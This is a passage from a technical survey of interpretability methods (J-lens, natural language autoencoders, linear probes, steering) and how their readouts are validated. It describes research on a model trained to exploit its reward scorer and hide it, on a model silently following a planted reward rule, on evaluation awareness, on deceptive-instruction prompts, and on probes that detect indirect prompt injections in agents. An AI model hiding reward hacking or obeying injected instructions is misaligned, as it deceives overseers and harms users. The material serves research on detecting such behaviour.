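In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those layers contain little that the model could put into words or the average derivative is unreliable so far from the output. This gap matters for the study of instructions because early layers are where Pola and Balasubramanian could flip an answer by swapping the state at an instruction word.

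Another limitation is that the lens applies J_l to a whole state in one context, while J_l is a derivative averaged over many contexts, and a derivative describes tiny changes. According to the outside review, this is likely to produce false positives as well as omissions.

Finally, the J-space part of a state accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, so most of what distinguishes one hidden state from another lies outside what the lens captures. This percentage doesn't measure how much information the J-space part holds or how much influence it has.

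*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a successful replication of the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens made from only 25 text samples. It also reports a new finding, that the readout on ambiguous sentences often contained Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Steering against those tokens made the model worse at identifying what kind of text it was given, although the reviewer calls these results preliminary. *JLence*, a public code project, reimplements the lens for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

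*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, reports the opposite result. The logit lens did better at all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The main score was how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token, a measure on which Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst. The J-lens also did worse on tokens further ahead, which is harder to dismiss because it should have an advantage there. But the replication did not test for unspoken intermediate steps, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

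### Readouts in sentences

Another way to get more than a single word from a hidden state is to have a language model describe it. Patchscopes, introduced by Ghandeharioun and colleagues in 2024, inserts the hidden state into a second prompt designed to elicit a description, then lets the model continue the text. The method requires no training, but the description depends on the wording of the second prompt and on the model that writes it.

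Activation oracles, which answer questions about hidden states, need training on examples for which the researcher already knows the answer. The question can also suggest the answer, so an oracle asked "Is the user Russian?" can make a plausible guess without using the hidden state.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did without questions. They started from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original vector:

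```
z = verbalizer( h(l,t) )
loss = average of || h(l,t) − reconstructor(z) ||²
```

Before the main training, both copies learned from summaries of the text leading up to each state. Without this step, some early runs drifted into garbled text. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states.

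The loss doesn't require the description to be true, and the two copies might develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it seems to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

The descriptions still contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These error rates cover only claims about the input text, since there is no text against which to check claims about what the model has inferred or intends.

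### How could anyone tell that a readout is correct?

At the last layer, the logit lens can be checked against the model's own output, but middle layers have no such reference. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives this as the reason for training a reconstructor, since nobody knows what an activation encodes and descriptions of it can't be checked directly. But good reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true claims hurt reconstruction more on average, but removing false claims on a related topic also hurt it somewhat.

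A middle state may contain a topic, a half-finished sum and a language to answer in, and a single word can't correctly describe all three. This would be true even if every state had one correct word by definition, for instance the word the model would output if the remaining layers processed that position without input from any other.

**Planted behaviour.** Researchers can instead test a lens on a model they have trained to behave in a known way. Anthropic had earlier trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to this model at the start of its replies. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the readout even for unrelated questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in the J-lens readout for a comparison model without the hidden goal, or in the logit lens readout for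 the trained model.

This result is impressive, but *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* warns that such training may distort a model's internals, for example by making the planted topic active all the time. A goal that arose naturally might be much harder to see.

In a test on a model with this hidden goal, AI agents using the natural language autoencoder could also identify the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of that same model, so it had the planted knowledge in its own weights. It may have added some of that knowledge to its descriptions after detecting only a hint of it in the hidden state. The choice of layer also mattered, as autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network mentioned specific biases but not the link to the scoring system.

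Tests like these are better at showing what a lens misses than how often it gives false positives. A commenter on the outside review tried to measure both, using a Qwen2.5-7B lens and cases in which a model had followed a hint without saying so. As a detector, the lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method based on word frequencies, a smaller lead than the commenter had required in advance. On control cases with nothing hidden, it scored 0.591, which the commenter counts as chance.

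When researchers can't observe the true answer, they can still change conditions that should affect it and check whether a method's output changes as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. These comparisons mostly showed the predicted differences in how often the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned testing. This supports using the descriptions to compare conditions, but it doesn't show that any single description is reliable. In one blackmail scenario, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model had expressed in its reasoning.

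**Interventions.** If a readout correctly identifies something the model uses, changing that thing should change the answer predictably. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

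In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging the animals took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answers directly. This counts against the objection that the "spider" direction might simply contain some of the answer "8", in which case both exchanges should work at the same depth. The evidence from the Qwen replication is less clear, as the reviewer found some prompts on which the two exchanges worked about equally well.

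Intervention can also show that an accurate readout controls only some of the model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. They then exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. When asked to name the language, the model now said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Similarly, if "French" appears in the readout after "Answer in French", some other part of the state may be making the model write in French.

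Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened by editing the autoencoder's descriptions. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's state at one token of the system prompt. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit did not add the word "odd" or a number, so it probably changed how the model treated the rule rather than just promoting a particular answer.

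**Agreement between methods.** A reading is more convincing when two methods agree on it, provided they don't share the same faults. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers. Vectors made by averaging hidden states, without the J-lens, pointed to the same layers. Agreement between the J-lens and the autoencoder is weaker evidence. The outside review notes that both rely on how the model's embedding space is organized, so they could make the same mistake.

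The most persuasive support for the autoencoder's descriptions came from the model's training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the prompt's most obvious Russian cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

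## Linear probes: decoding an instruction from hidden states

A lens turns a hidden state into a list of words, which may not include the word that would identify an instruction. A linear probe is a narrower test, a classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label that the researcher picks in advance. Probes take little compute to train and are often very accurate, but their accuracy is hard to interpret because a probe can use anything in the hidden state that correlates with the label.

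### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to use hidden states to tell "Answer in French." from "Answer in English." They first write a few hundred questions and put each instruction in front of every question, which gives pairs of prompts that differ only in the instruction. They then run the model on all the prompts and save each layer's hidden state at one position, often the last prompt token. Prompts with the French instruction get the label y = 1, and those with the English instruction get y = 0. The researcher trains a separate probe for each layer.

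The simplest kind of probe subtracts one average from another:

```
v = (mean of h(l,t) where y = 1) − (mean of h(l,t) where y = 0)
score = v · h(l,t)
```

If the score is above a threshold, such as the midpoint between the two groups' average scores, the probe predicts "French".

In the cat/chat example, the middle state was (2, -1, 3) with the French instruction and (2, -1, 0) with the English one, and the logit lens gave both the same scores. Suppose a question about a dog gives (-2, 0, 3) with the French instruction and (-2, 0, 0) with the English one. Subtracting the mean of the two English states from the mean of the two French states gives the probe direction (0, 0, 3). The dot product with this direction is 9 for both French states and 0 for both English states, so the probe distinguishes the two instructions.

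The pairing matters because without it the probe can learn the wrong distinction. If the researcher trains only on the French cat prompt and the English dog prompt, v becomes (4, -1, 3). This separates the two training prompts easily, with scores of 18 and -8, but the probe has mostly learned to tell cats from dogs. It therefore misclassifies the other two prompts. The English cat prompt scores 9, above the midpoint of 5, and the French dog prompt scores 1, below it.

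The other common method is logistic regression:

```
p = σ( w · h(l,t) + b )
loss = − average of [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]
```

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so p is the predicted probability that y = 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to reduce the loss. Difference of means uses only the centres of the two groups, while logistic regression can also give less weight to coordinates that vary for unrelated reasons. This usually makes logistic regression more accurate, but also better at exploiting accidental cues. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), describes another option, which takes the main direction of variation among the differences between paired states.

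The researcher then tests the probe on prompts not used in training. Many studies report the result as an AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

Trying many layers and reporting the best one inflates the result, since some layer will do well by luck. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built 480 probes, one for each of six datasets at each of 80 layers, to detect whether a model was being tested. It used one set of questions to pick the best probe from each dataset, then ran further tests on those six. Their scores on the first set are optimistic because of this selection, so the later tests are better evidence of how well the probes work.

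### Has the agent read an injected instruction?

Probes for instructions can predict different things. Usama and Chang's classifiers identified the category of a system prompt, and others could detect whether the system and user instructions conflict. The prompt's text determines both labels. A probe could also predict whether the model will follow the instruction, but that label depends on what the model does next.

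A recent example of a label determined by the text involves AI agents, which are models that act through tools, for example by reading email. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email or web page that the agent will read. This is called indirect prompt injection. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect these instructions each time the agent was about to act. The label was positive if the latest tool result contained an injected instruction, whether or not the agent then obeyed it.

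Their data came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. They combined four system prompts, four task environments and six attacks into 92 settings. They trained the probes on eight settings, and the strictest test used 16 others in which the system prompt, environment and attack were all new. They took the hidden states from next to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model generated anything.

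Across eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the best layer's probe scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on the strict test, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. Dong and colleagues used the same test to choose the best layer, so the probe scores are slightly inflated.

Two of the four held-out attacks also closely resemble one of the two training attacks. That training attack is a long message with a short preface, followed by the words "This is an important message from me". The two held-out attacks use nearly the same message without the preface, and one of them adds a list of tool calls. A probe that had learned this message's wording would do well on half of the strict test.

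Further experiments partly answer this objection by showing that the probes detect more than a fixed phrase. When another language model kept rewriting an injected instruction until it fooled the agent, the existing probes scored 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. When the researchers instead added a line to the tool result telling the model not to encode its awareness of the injection, the scores were 1.000 and 0.956. A Qwen3-8B probe also scored 0.965 on two other benchmarks. However, neither attack used the probes' scores to search for wording that would evade them.

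The probes may still be detecting something fairly simple. In Qwen3.5-9B, the best layer was the second of 32, which is too early for much reasoning about the attacker's aims. When Qwen3-8B was given transcripts produced by other models, a probe on its hidden states did about as well as those models' own probes. The text itself contains the information, so a probe need not reflect anything specific to the agent under attack.

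Dong and colleagues also tested 128 possible explanations of what the probe detects. They put a two-option question about each explanation at the start of the model's reasoning, compared the probabilities of the options, and checked which answers best matched the probe's scores. "Prompt-injection risk is present" ranked anywhere from 3rd to 87th. For two of the Qwen models, the best match was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond." If that is what the probe detects, it might also give a high score to a harmless instruction in a tool result.

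A model's hidden states can contain this information even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. On the eight hardest settings, attacks on an undefended Qwen3-8B succeeded 47.2% of the time. When a high probe score triggered a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, the rate fell to 2.9%. Adding the warning on every turn gave a similar rate, 3.6%, so the probe mainly helped by reducing the warning's interference with ordinary tasks. The agent completed 69.1% of those tasks when the warning depended on the probe score, compared with 54.3% when it appeared on every turn.

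### Which answer was the model told to give?

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, gave models factual statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and asked for a one-word answer, "True" or "False". The truthful prompt described the model as an honest assistant and instructed it to assess the statement correctly. The deceptive prompt described it as dishonest and instructed it to assess the statement incorrectly. A neutral prompt left out the character description. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly 97% of the time under the neutral and truthful prompts, but 10% under the deceptive one.

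For each prompt and layer, Long and colleagues trained a logistic probe on 5,000 hidden states from the last position before the answer, and tested it on 5,000 others about topics absent from the training data. The probe's label was the verdict the model had been told to give, so a true statement was labeled "False" under the deceptive prompt. The probes predicted the verdict with high accuracy under all three prompts, peaking near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. The Llama probes also generalized to statements joined by "and" or "or" and to less tidy factual claims, while a plain logistic probe on Gemma was much less consistent.

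The probes show that the models encode something close to the truth of the statement even when told to lie, but not that the models had computed the false answer. Each probe was given examples with only one instruction, and under the deceptive prompt the label is always the opposite of the truth. A probe that detects only whether a statement is true, such as "Tokyo is in Japan", can therefore predict the answer the model was told to give perfectly if its weights are reversed.

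Long and colleagues suggest that the factual signal persists to the middle of the network and that later layers reverse the output. This is plausible, but probes trained separately on each prompt can't establish it. A better test would train one probe on the neutral prompt and apply it unchanged to the deceptive one. If it still predicted the truth, the probe's direction would represent the fact. If it predicted the instructed verdict instead, the direction would represent the planned answer.

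Another of their measurements, however, is relevant to the instruction. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and compared the average features under each prompt. In Llama, the truthful and deceptive averages diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while the truthful and neutral averages kept a cosine similarity above 0.95. The truthful and deceptive prompts have almost the same length and structure, so extra words can't explain the difference. It might come from the deceptive prompt's meaning, or just from words such as "dishonest".

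### Will the model comply?

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, made an early attempt to predict compliance. They trained probes on cases where a model had followed an instruction and cases where it had failed, and found a direction that predicted success, which they called the instruction-following dimension. It worked for new tasks but not for new types of instruction, so the name is too broad. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) have since asked whether instruction following is a single process.

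Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, studied rules that came from training rather than from the prompt. Agarwal fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, then trained probes to predict from the last prompt token's hidden state whether each ingredient would be absent from the model's recipe. The probes were trained on 900 dishes and tested on 100 new ones.

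Always guessing "absent" would be right 65% of the time, and every probe beat that. But some ingredients are absent much more often than others. A predictor that ignores the hidden state and gives the usual answer for each ingredient scores 77.4%. Against this baseline, the results look much weaker:

| Layer | Linear probe | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| 16 | 79.4% | 82.6% |
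| 24 | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| 32 (last) | 68.4% | 78.4% |

At layer 8, both kinds of probe matched the baseline exactly on all five ingredients, so they had learned nothing about individual dishes. The best probe result was only 6.4 points above the baseline, and the improvement came entirely from soy sauce and sugar. The model's own answers about which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes better than any probe, at 87.8%.

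Even the 6.4 points may have nothing to do with the rules. Agarwal points out that soy sauce can be absent because the model avoided it or because the dish was Scandinavian salmon. A probe that detects the cuisine would improve on the baseline mainly for ingredients whose use varies by cuisine, such as soy sauce.

Another doubt is that the probes may have been trained to detect the effect of a rule that the model was hardly following. The models fine-tuned to avoid the five ingredients left all of them out for about 90% of dishes, but garlic was absent from only 19% of the recipes used to make the probe's labels. A model that complied 90% of the time could not have produced that figure.

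### Every prompt leaves a trace

If a probe beats its baseline, the hidden states contain something related to the label. This is less surprising when the prompt's text determines the label, because two different prompts almost surely give different final hidden states at their last token, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A mapping is called injective if different inputs never share an output.

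The proof starts from two prompts, s and s', and measures the gap between their last hidden states as a function of the model's weights θ:

```
D(θ) = || h_final(s; θ) − h_final(s'; θ) ||²
```

The operations in a standard transformer are smooth enough to make D analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. One choice of weights that separates the prompts makes D nonzero and therefore rules out the first case. If the prompts differ early on, for instance, one attention head can copy the differing token to the last position. Weights picked at random from a continuous distribution then have probability zero of making D zero. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a finite number of ordinary training steps can't move them to such a point.

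Experiments are consistent with the theorem. Among 100,000 prompts, which make about five billion pairs, no two gave the same last-token state in any model or layer tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last, both well above the 0.000001 threshold for counting two states as the same. The result still held after rounding the weights to four bits.

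We therefore learn almost nothing about a model from seeing its hidden states change when the prompt changes. The same would happen in an untrained network with random weights. Practically every instruction leaves a trace in the hidden states, including ones that the model ignores or can't understand.

However, the theorem doesn't imply that the trace is large or easy to read. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered whole prompts from GPT-2 Small, but their algorithm used the hidden states at every position and searched for each token by running candidates through the model. They leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. A linear probe that works on new prompts shows that the label shifts the states in a consistent direction, which injectivity doesn't guarantee.

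### Enough dimensions can separate any labels

On the training data, even that consistency comes for free. A linear probe for hidden states with d coordinates has d weights and one offset, so it has d + 1 numbers to adjust. To fit n examples perfectly, it is enough to solve n equations:

```
w · h_i + b = +1 for examples with label 1, −1 for examples with label 0
```

When n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, these equations have a solution for every possible labelling. General position means that the points have no special alignment, such as three on one line in a plane. With two coordinates, a straight line can separate any three such points under every labelling. A line can't always do this for four points, because no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

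Each hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so a linear probe can normally fit any labelling of up to 4,097 prompts, even a random one. With twice as many prompts, it can still fit half of all possible labellings. Many probing studies use far fewer prompts than this, so perfect training accuracy is expected and only accuracy on held-out data is informative.

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to detect injected instructions in an agent that reads web pages. The probe used 107,520 numbers per example, taken from several layers and positions, but had only a few hundred training examples. When they trained it on shuffled labels, it still reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the training data, but scored 0.492, about chance, on test data with the real labels.

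Shuffling the labels is a useful check for leakage between the training and held-out sets. If a probe trained on shuffled labels still does well on held-out examples, something has leaked. Because neighbouring tokens in a prompt have similar hidden states, the shuffle needs to keep their labels together. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this by moving whole sequences of labels from one text to another. On a simple task where the real probes were almost perfect, its control probes, trained on the shuffled labels, stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline.

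For the same reason, a researcher should hold out whole prompts, with all their tokens and both members of each pair. Holding out paraphrases of the instruction also helps, because a probe trained on "Answer in French." might only detect the word "French". If it also recognizes "Write for a reader in Lyon who speaks no English", it is probably detecting something closer to the meaning.

### Length, format and wording

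Holding out prompts doesn't help if the training and test sets share an accidental cue. This is the cat-and-dog problem from the toy model, and it is common in real data because adding an instruction to a prompt changes much more than the prompt's meaning.

Li and colleagues tested for it directly. In one condition, a banner with a malicious instruction covered part of the agent's screenshot, and the probe scored 0.998 at telling these screens from clean ones. They then drew other banners in the same place, font and colour, and applied the same probe without retraining it:

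| Banner | AUROC against clean screens | AUROC of malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | n/a |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe couldn't distinguish malicious instructions from gibberish. It did somewhat better at distinguishing them from harmless instructions, so it may have detected a little of the meaning, but the test used only five harmless instructions and 20 screens. Most of the 0.998 score seems to come from the presence of banner text.

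For instructions hidden in ordinary text, the probe scored 0.705 and 0.771 in two conditions. A classifier that used four numbers, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, scored 1.000 in both. The comparison is a little unfair because clean prompts have an added length of zero by definition, but it shows that this test did not distinguish a detector of malicious content from a detector of extra text.

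Dong and colleagues reply that such shortcuts are mostly a problem for small datasets, such as the 80 agent runs used by Li and colleagues. In their experiments, the gap between training and held-out scores shrank as the training set grew. This eases the concern about cues specific to a few settings, but it doesn't rule out cues that every injection shares, such as a command addressed to the assistant. A random direction is also a weak baseline, and a classifier given only the words of the tool result would be a stronger one.

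Research on whether models can tell that they are being tested has had the same problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote ordinary user requests in the format of benchmark questions, and a standard probe wrongly classified 94.5% of them as tests. A new probe, trained on data in which format and purpose varied independently, misclassified only 7.2%. The model's states did contain information about purpose, but the first probe relied on format because it was an easier guide.

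Matching the prompts carefully helps. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs with the same style, length and topic, none of them from its test sets. But wording can still matter. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as real use, then combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task identical. Two difference-of-means directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

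The wording even changed the main conclusion about whether larger models are better at noticing tests, a question some earlier studies had asked. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between size and probe score ranged from -0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording. Four models are very few for a correlation, but Noël found both positive and negative correlations in two other model families too. A direction from one wording is therefore weak evidence about a concept, and researchers need to test several wordings to show that their result doesn't depend on a particular one.

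Noël also checked the test set, which *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* had used to select its probes. A classifier that only counted words separated the set's two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, because one class consisted of multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests. Noël then made meaningless directions by randomly reversing the difference within each training pair, and scored them in the usual way, taking the best layer. Their scores were between 70% and 116% as far from chance as the published ones. This means 0.5 was the wrong baseline, though the models may still notice tests.

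### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe can also score well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. A probe can learn this only by memorizing words one at a time. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

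```
selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task
```

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The neural network was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, which is a good argument for linear probes.

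A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe that memorizes words can succeed even on held-out sentences, which it can't do with shuffled labels. For an instruction probe, a researcher could give each user question a random label and test the probe on the same questions with reworded instructions. The best control depends on what the probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching a state from a written chain of reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so one control gave every position its own random label and another shuffled the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they had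 learned more than position.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that selectivity is also flawed. Control tasks assume that the hidden states don't contain the random labels, but the states do encode which word is present, and a probe can use the word to look up its label. High accuracy on a control task can therefore come from words being easy to identify as well as from a powerful probe. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer was slightly better than the second for tagging parts of speech but had lower selectivity, perhaps because words are easier to identify there.

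Contrary to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, high selectivity does not show that a representation encodes the target property, because a control task tests only for memorization. Banner text changes the hidden states consistently, so a probe that detects the banner text could have high selectivity without detecting anything about malicious instructions.

A probe can also be trained on a network with the same design but random weights. This network's hidden states still differ between prompts, and its attention heads still mix information from earlier tokens into later positions, so the probe may detect a distinctive word such as "French". Only accuracy above that level is due to the language model's training. Dong and colleagues made a milder comparison, using two base models without chat training. Probes on these models scored 0.964 and 0.945 on the strict test, so the ability to register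 injected instructions comes mostly from training on ordinary text prediction.

### When a probe fails

Suppose a prompt contains a question in English or French and asks for an answer in one of those languages. One coordinate of the hidden state is +1 if the question is in French and -1 if it is in English, and another encodes the requested answer language in the same way. A researcher wants to detect prompts that call for a change of language. These prompts have the states (1, -1) and (-1, 1), while the others have (1, 1) and (-1, -1). Both groups average to (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates the groups. A linear probe therefore fails even though the state contains the necessary information, which could be recovered by multiplying the two coordinates.

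The layers that follow are not linear, so the model could use information that a linear probe misses. Researchers often check for this by training a small neural network as a second probe. In Agarwal's last layer, the linear probe fell 9 points below the baseline, while the neural network was 1 point above it. But in one comparison in *Refit the Probe*, a linear probe scored 0.560 and a neural network 0.525, which makes it less likely that the linear probe's score was limited by its being linear. Even if both probes fail, the information may still be present, because a neural network also needs enough examples to learn from.

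The probe may also be reading the wrong tokens or layers. Agarwal's read one token at four layers, and some information about a recipe may arise only as the model writes the recipe. Dong and colleagues found that the signal of an injected instruction was strongest near the start of the assistant's turn and weaker after the model had written a tool call. A probe can't decode an instruction from tokens that come before it, because hidden states contain no information from later tokens.

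Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason when a probe on the last token fails. This is true for labels that depend only on the prompt's text, such as which instruction it contains, but not for whether the model will comply if the software picks tokens at random from the model's probabilities. The model can then follow the instruction on one run and not on the next, given the same prompt, and no probe on the prompt's hidden states could predict which will happen.

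## Whether the model uses what can be read

A probe that detects an instruction on new prompts shows that some feature of the hidden states varies with the instruction. But the model's later layers may not use that feature. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden states and check whether the answer changes.

### How an accurate probe can find a useless direction

Suppose the hidden states in the cat/chat example have a fourth coordinate that no later layer uses. Asking for French raises the third coordinate by 3 on average and the fourth by 1. The third also varies more between prompts, with a standard deviation of 2, compared with 0.1 for the fourth.

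The difference of means is (0, 0, 3, 1). If the variation follows a bell curve, a probe along this direction classifies about 80% of prompts correctly. When coordinates vary independently, the most accurate linear probe divides each difference by that coordinate's variance. Here that gives the direction (0, 0, 0.75, 100), and a probe along it makes almost no mistakes. But it relies almost entirely on the fourth coordinate, which can't affect the answer.

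Now take the English cat prompt, with the state (2, -1, 0, 0), and steer it by adding a vector of length 3 along each direction:

| Direction | Accuracy as a probe | Later score for "cat" | Later score for "chat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | about 80% | 2 | 2.9 |
| Most accurate probe | almost 100% | 2 | 1.0 |

The less accurate direction switches the answer to "chat", and the more accurate one leaves it at "cat".

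Real models show the same pattern. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) used steering to discourage Llama-3.1-70B from calling tools. A linear probe separated headings that introduce code from headings that introduce reasoning with an AUROC of 1.000. Steering along the probe's direction left an average of 1.235 tool uses, while steering along the difference of means at the same strength left 0.235.

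*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) attributes such failures to directions that predict a concept but have little effect on later layers. Probes restricted to directions with a large effect on later layers were much better for steering and detected the concept about as well as unrestricted probes. For this reason, *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading and steering together as a stronger test than either alone.

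### What patching and steering can show

Activation patching needs three runs. In the example from *PatchLens* (2026), the source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and the target prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The third run uses the target prompt but overwrites one hidden state with the matching state from the source run:

```
effect = P("Paris" | target prompt, one state patched) − P("Paris" | target prompt)
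```

A large effect means that copying the state is enough, in this context, to change the answer. Patching copies the whole state, so the effect doesn't show which part was responsible. In the toy model, patching would copy both coordinates, including the one that doesn't matter. Late in the network, the state at the last prompt token may also contain the chosen answer, so copying it can transfer the answer without transferring the instruction.

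A null result is harder to interpret. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output to mean that the model encoded the information elsewhere, but there are other explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, points out that several circuits may do the same job and that a copied state may not fit its new context.

A state may also matter only in combination with another. Vaidvanathan and Arbour (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the usual patching score mixes a component's own effect with its interactions with other components. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, this mixing made some components look irrelevant and others look more important than they were. The interaction part of the score grows with the distance between the original state and its replacement, which is a good reason to use prompts that differ as little as possible.

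Steering can test a single direction. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) computed vectors for instructions such as "answer in JSON" by taking the mean difference between last-token states on the same requests with and without the instruction. They then added each vector to the activations at one layer, at every token position, on new requests that contained no instruction.

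Across four models, steering with the vector raised the share of answers that met the format from about 10% to about 30%. When the instruction was written in the prompt instead, the share was between 60% and 90%. The vector therefore captures some of what the instruction does, but much less than all of it.

The vectors also captured concepts associated with the instructions. When projected through the unembedding matrix, the vector for JSON gave high scores to "{" and "JSON", and the vector for answering in Urdu gave high scores to "Islam" and "Pakistan". A vector like the Urdu one may steer the topic of a response as well as its language.

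### Task vectors and function vectors

Research on vectors that can stand in for a prompt grew rapidly in 2023, with studies of tasks taught by worked examples. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) showed that a model could often perform such a task given only the new question and one "task vector", a hidden state computed from the examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built a similar vector from the outputs of attention heads. They gave the model examples with shuffled answers, restored one head's normal output at a time to see which heads helped most, and added up those heads' average outputs. On six tasks, adding this "function vector" to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, raised its accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only questions it could answer with examples. The vector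 had much less effect when added in late layers, so it seems to trigger a computation that later layers carry out.

### Copying an instruction into a run that lacks it

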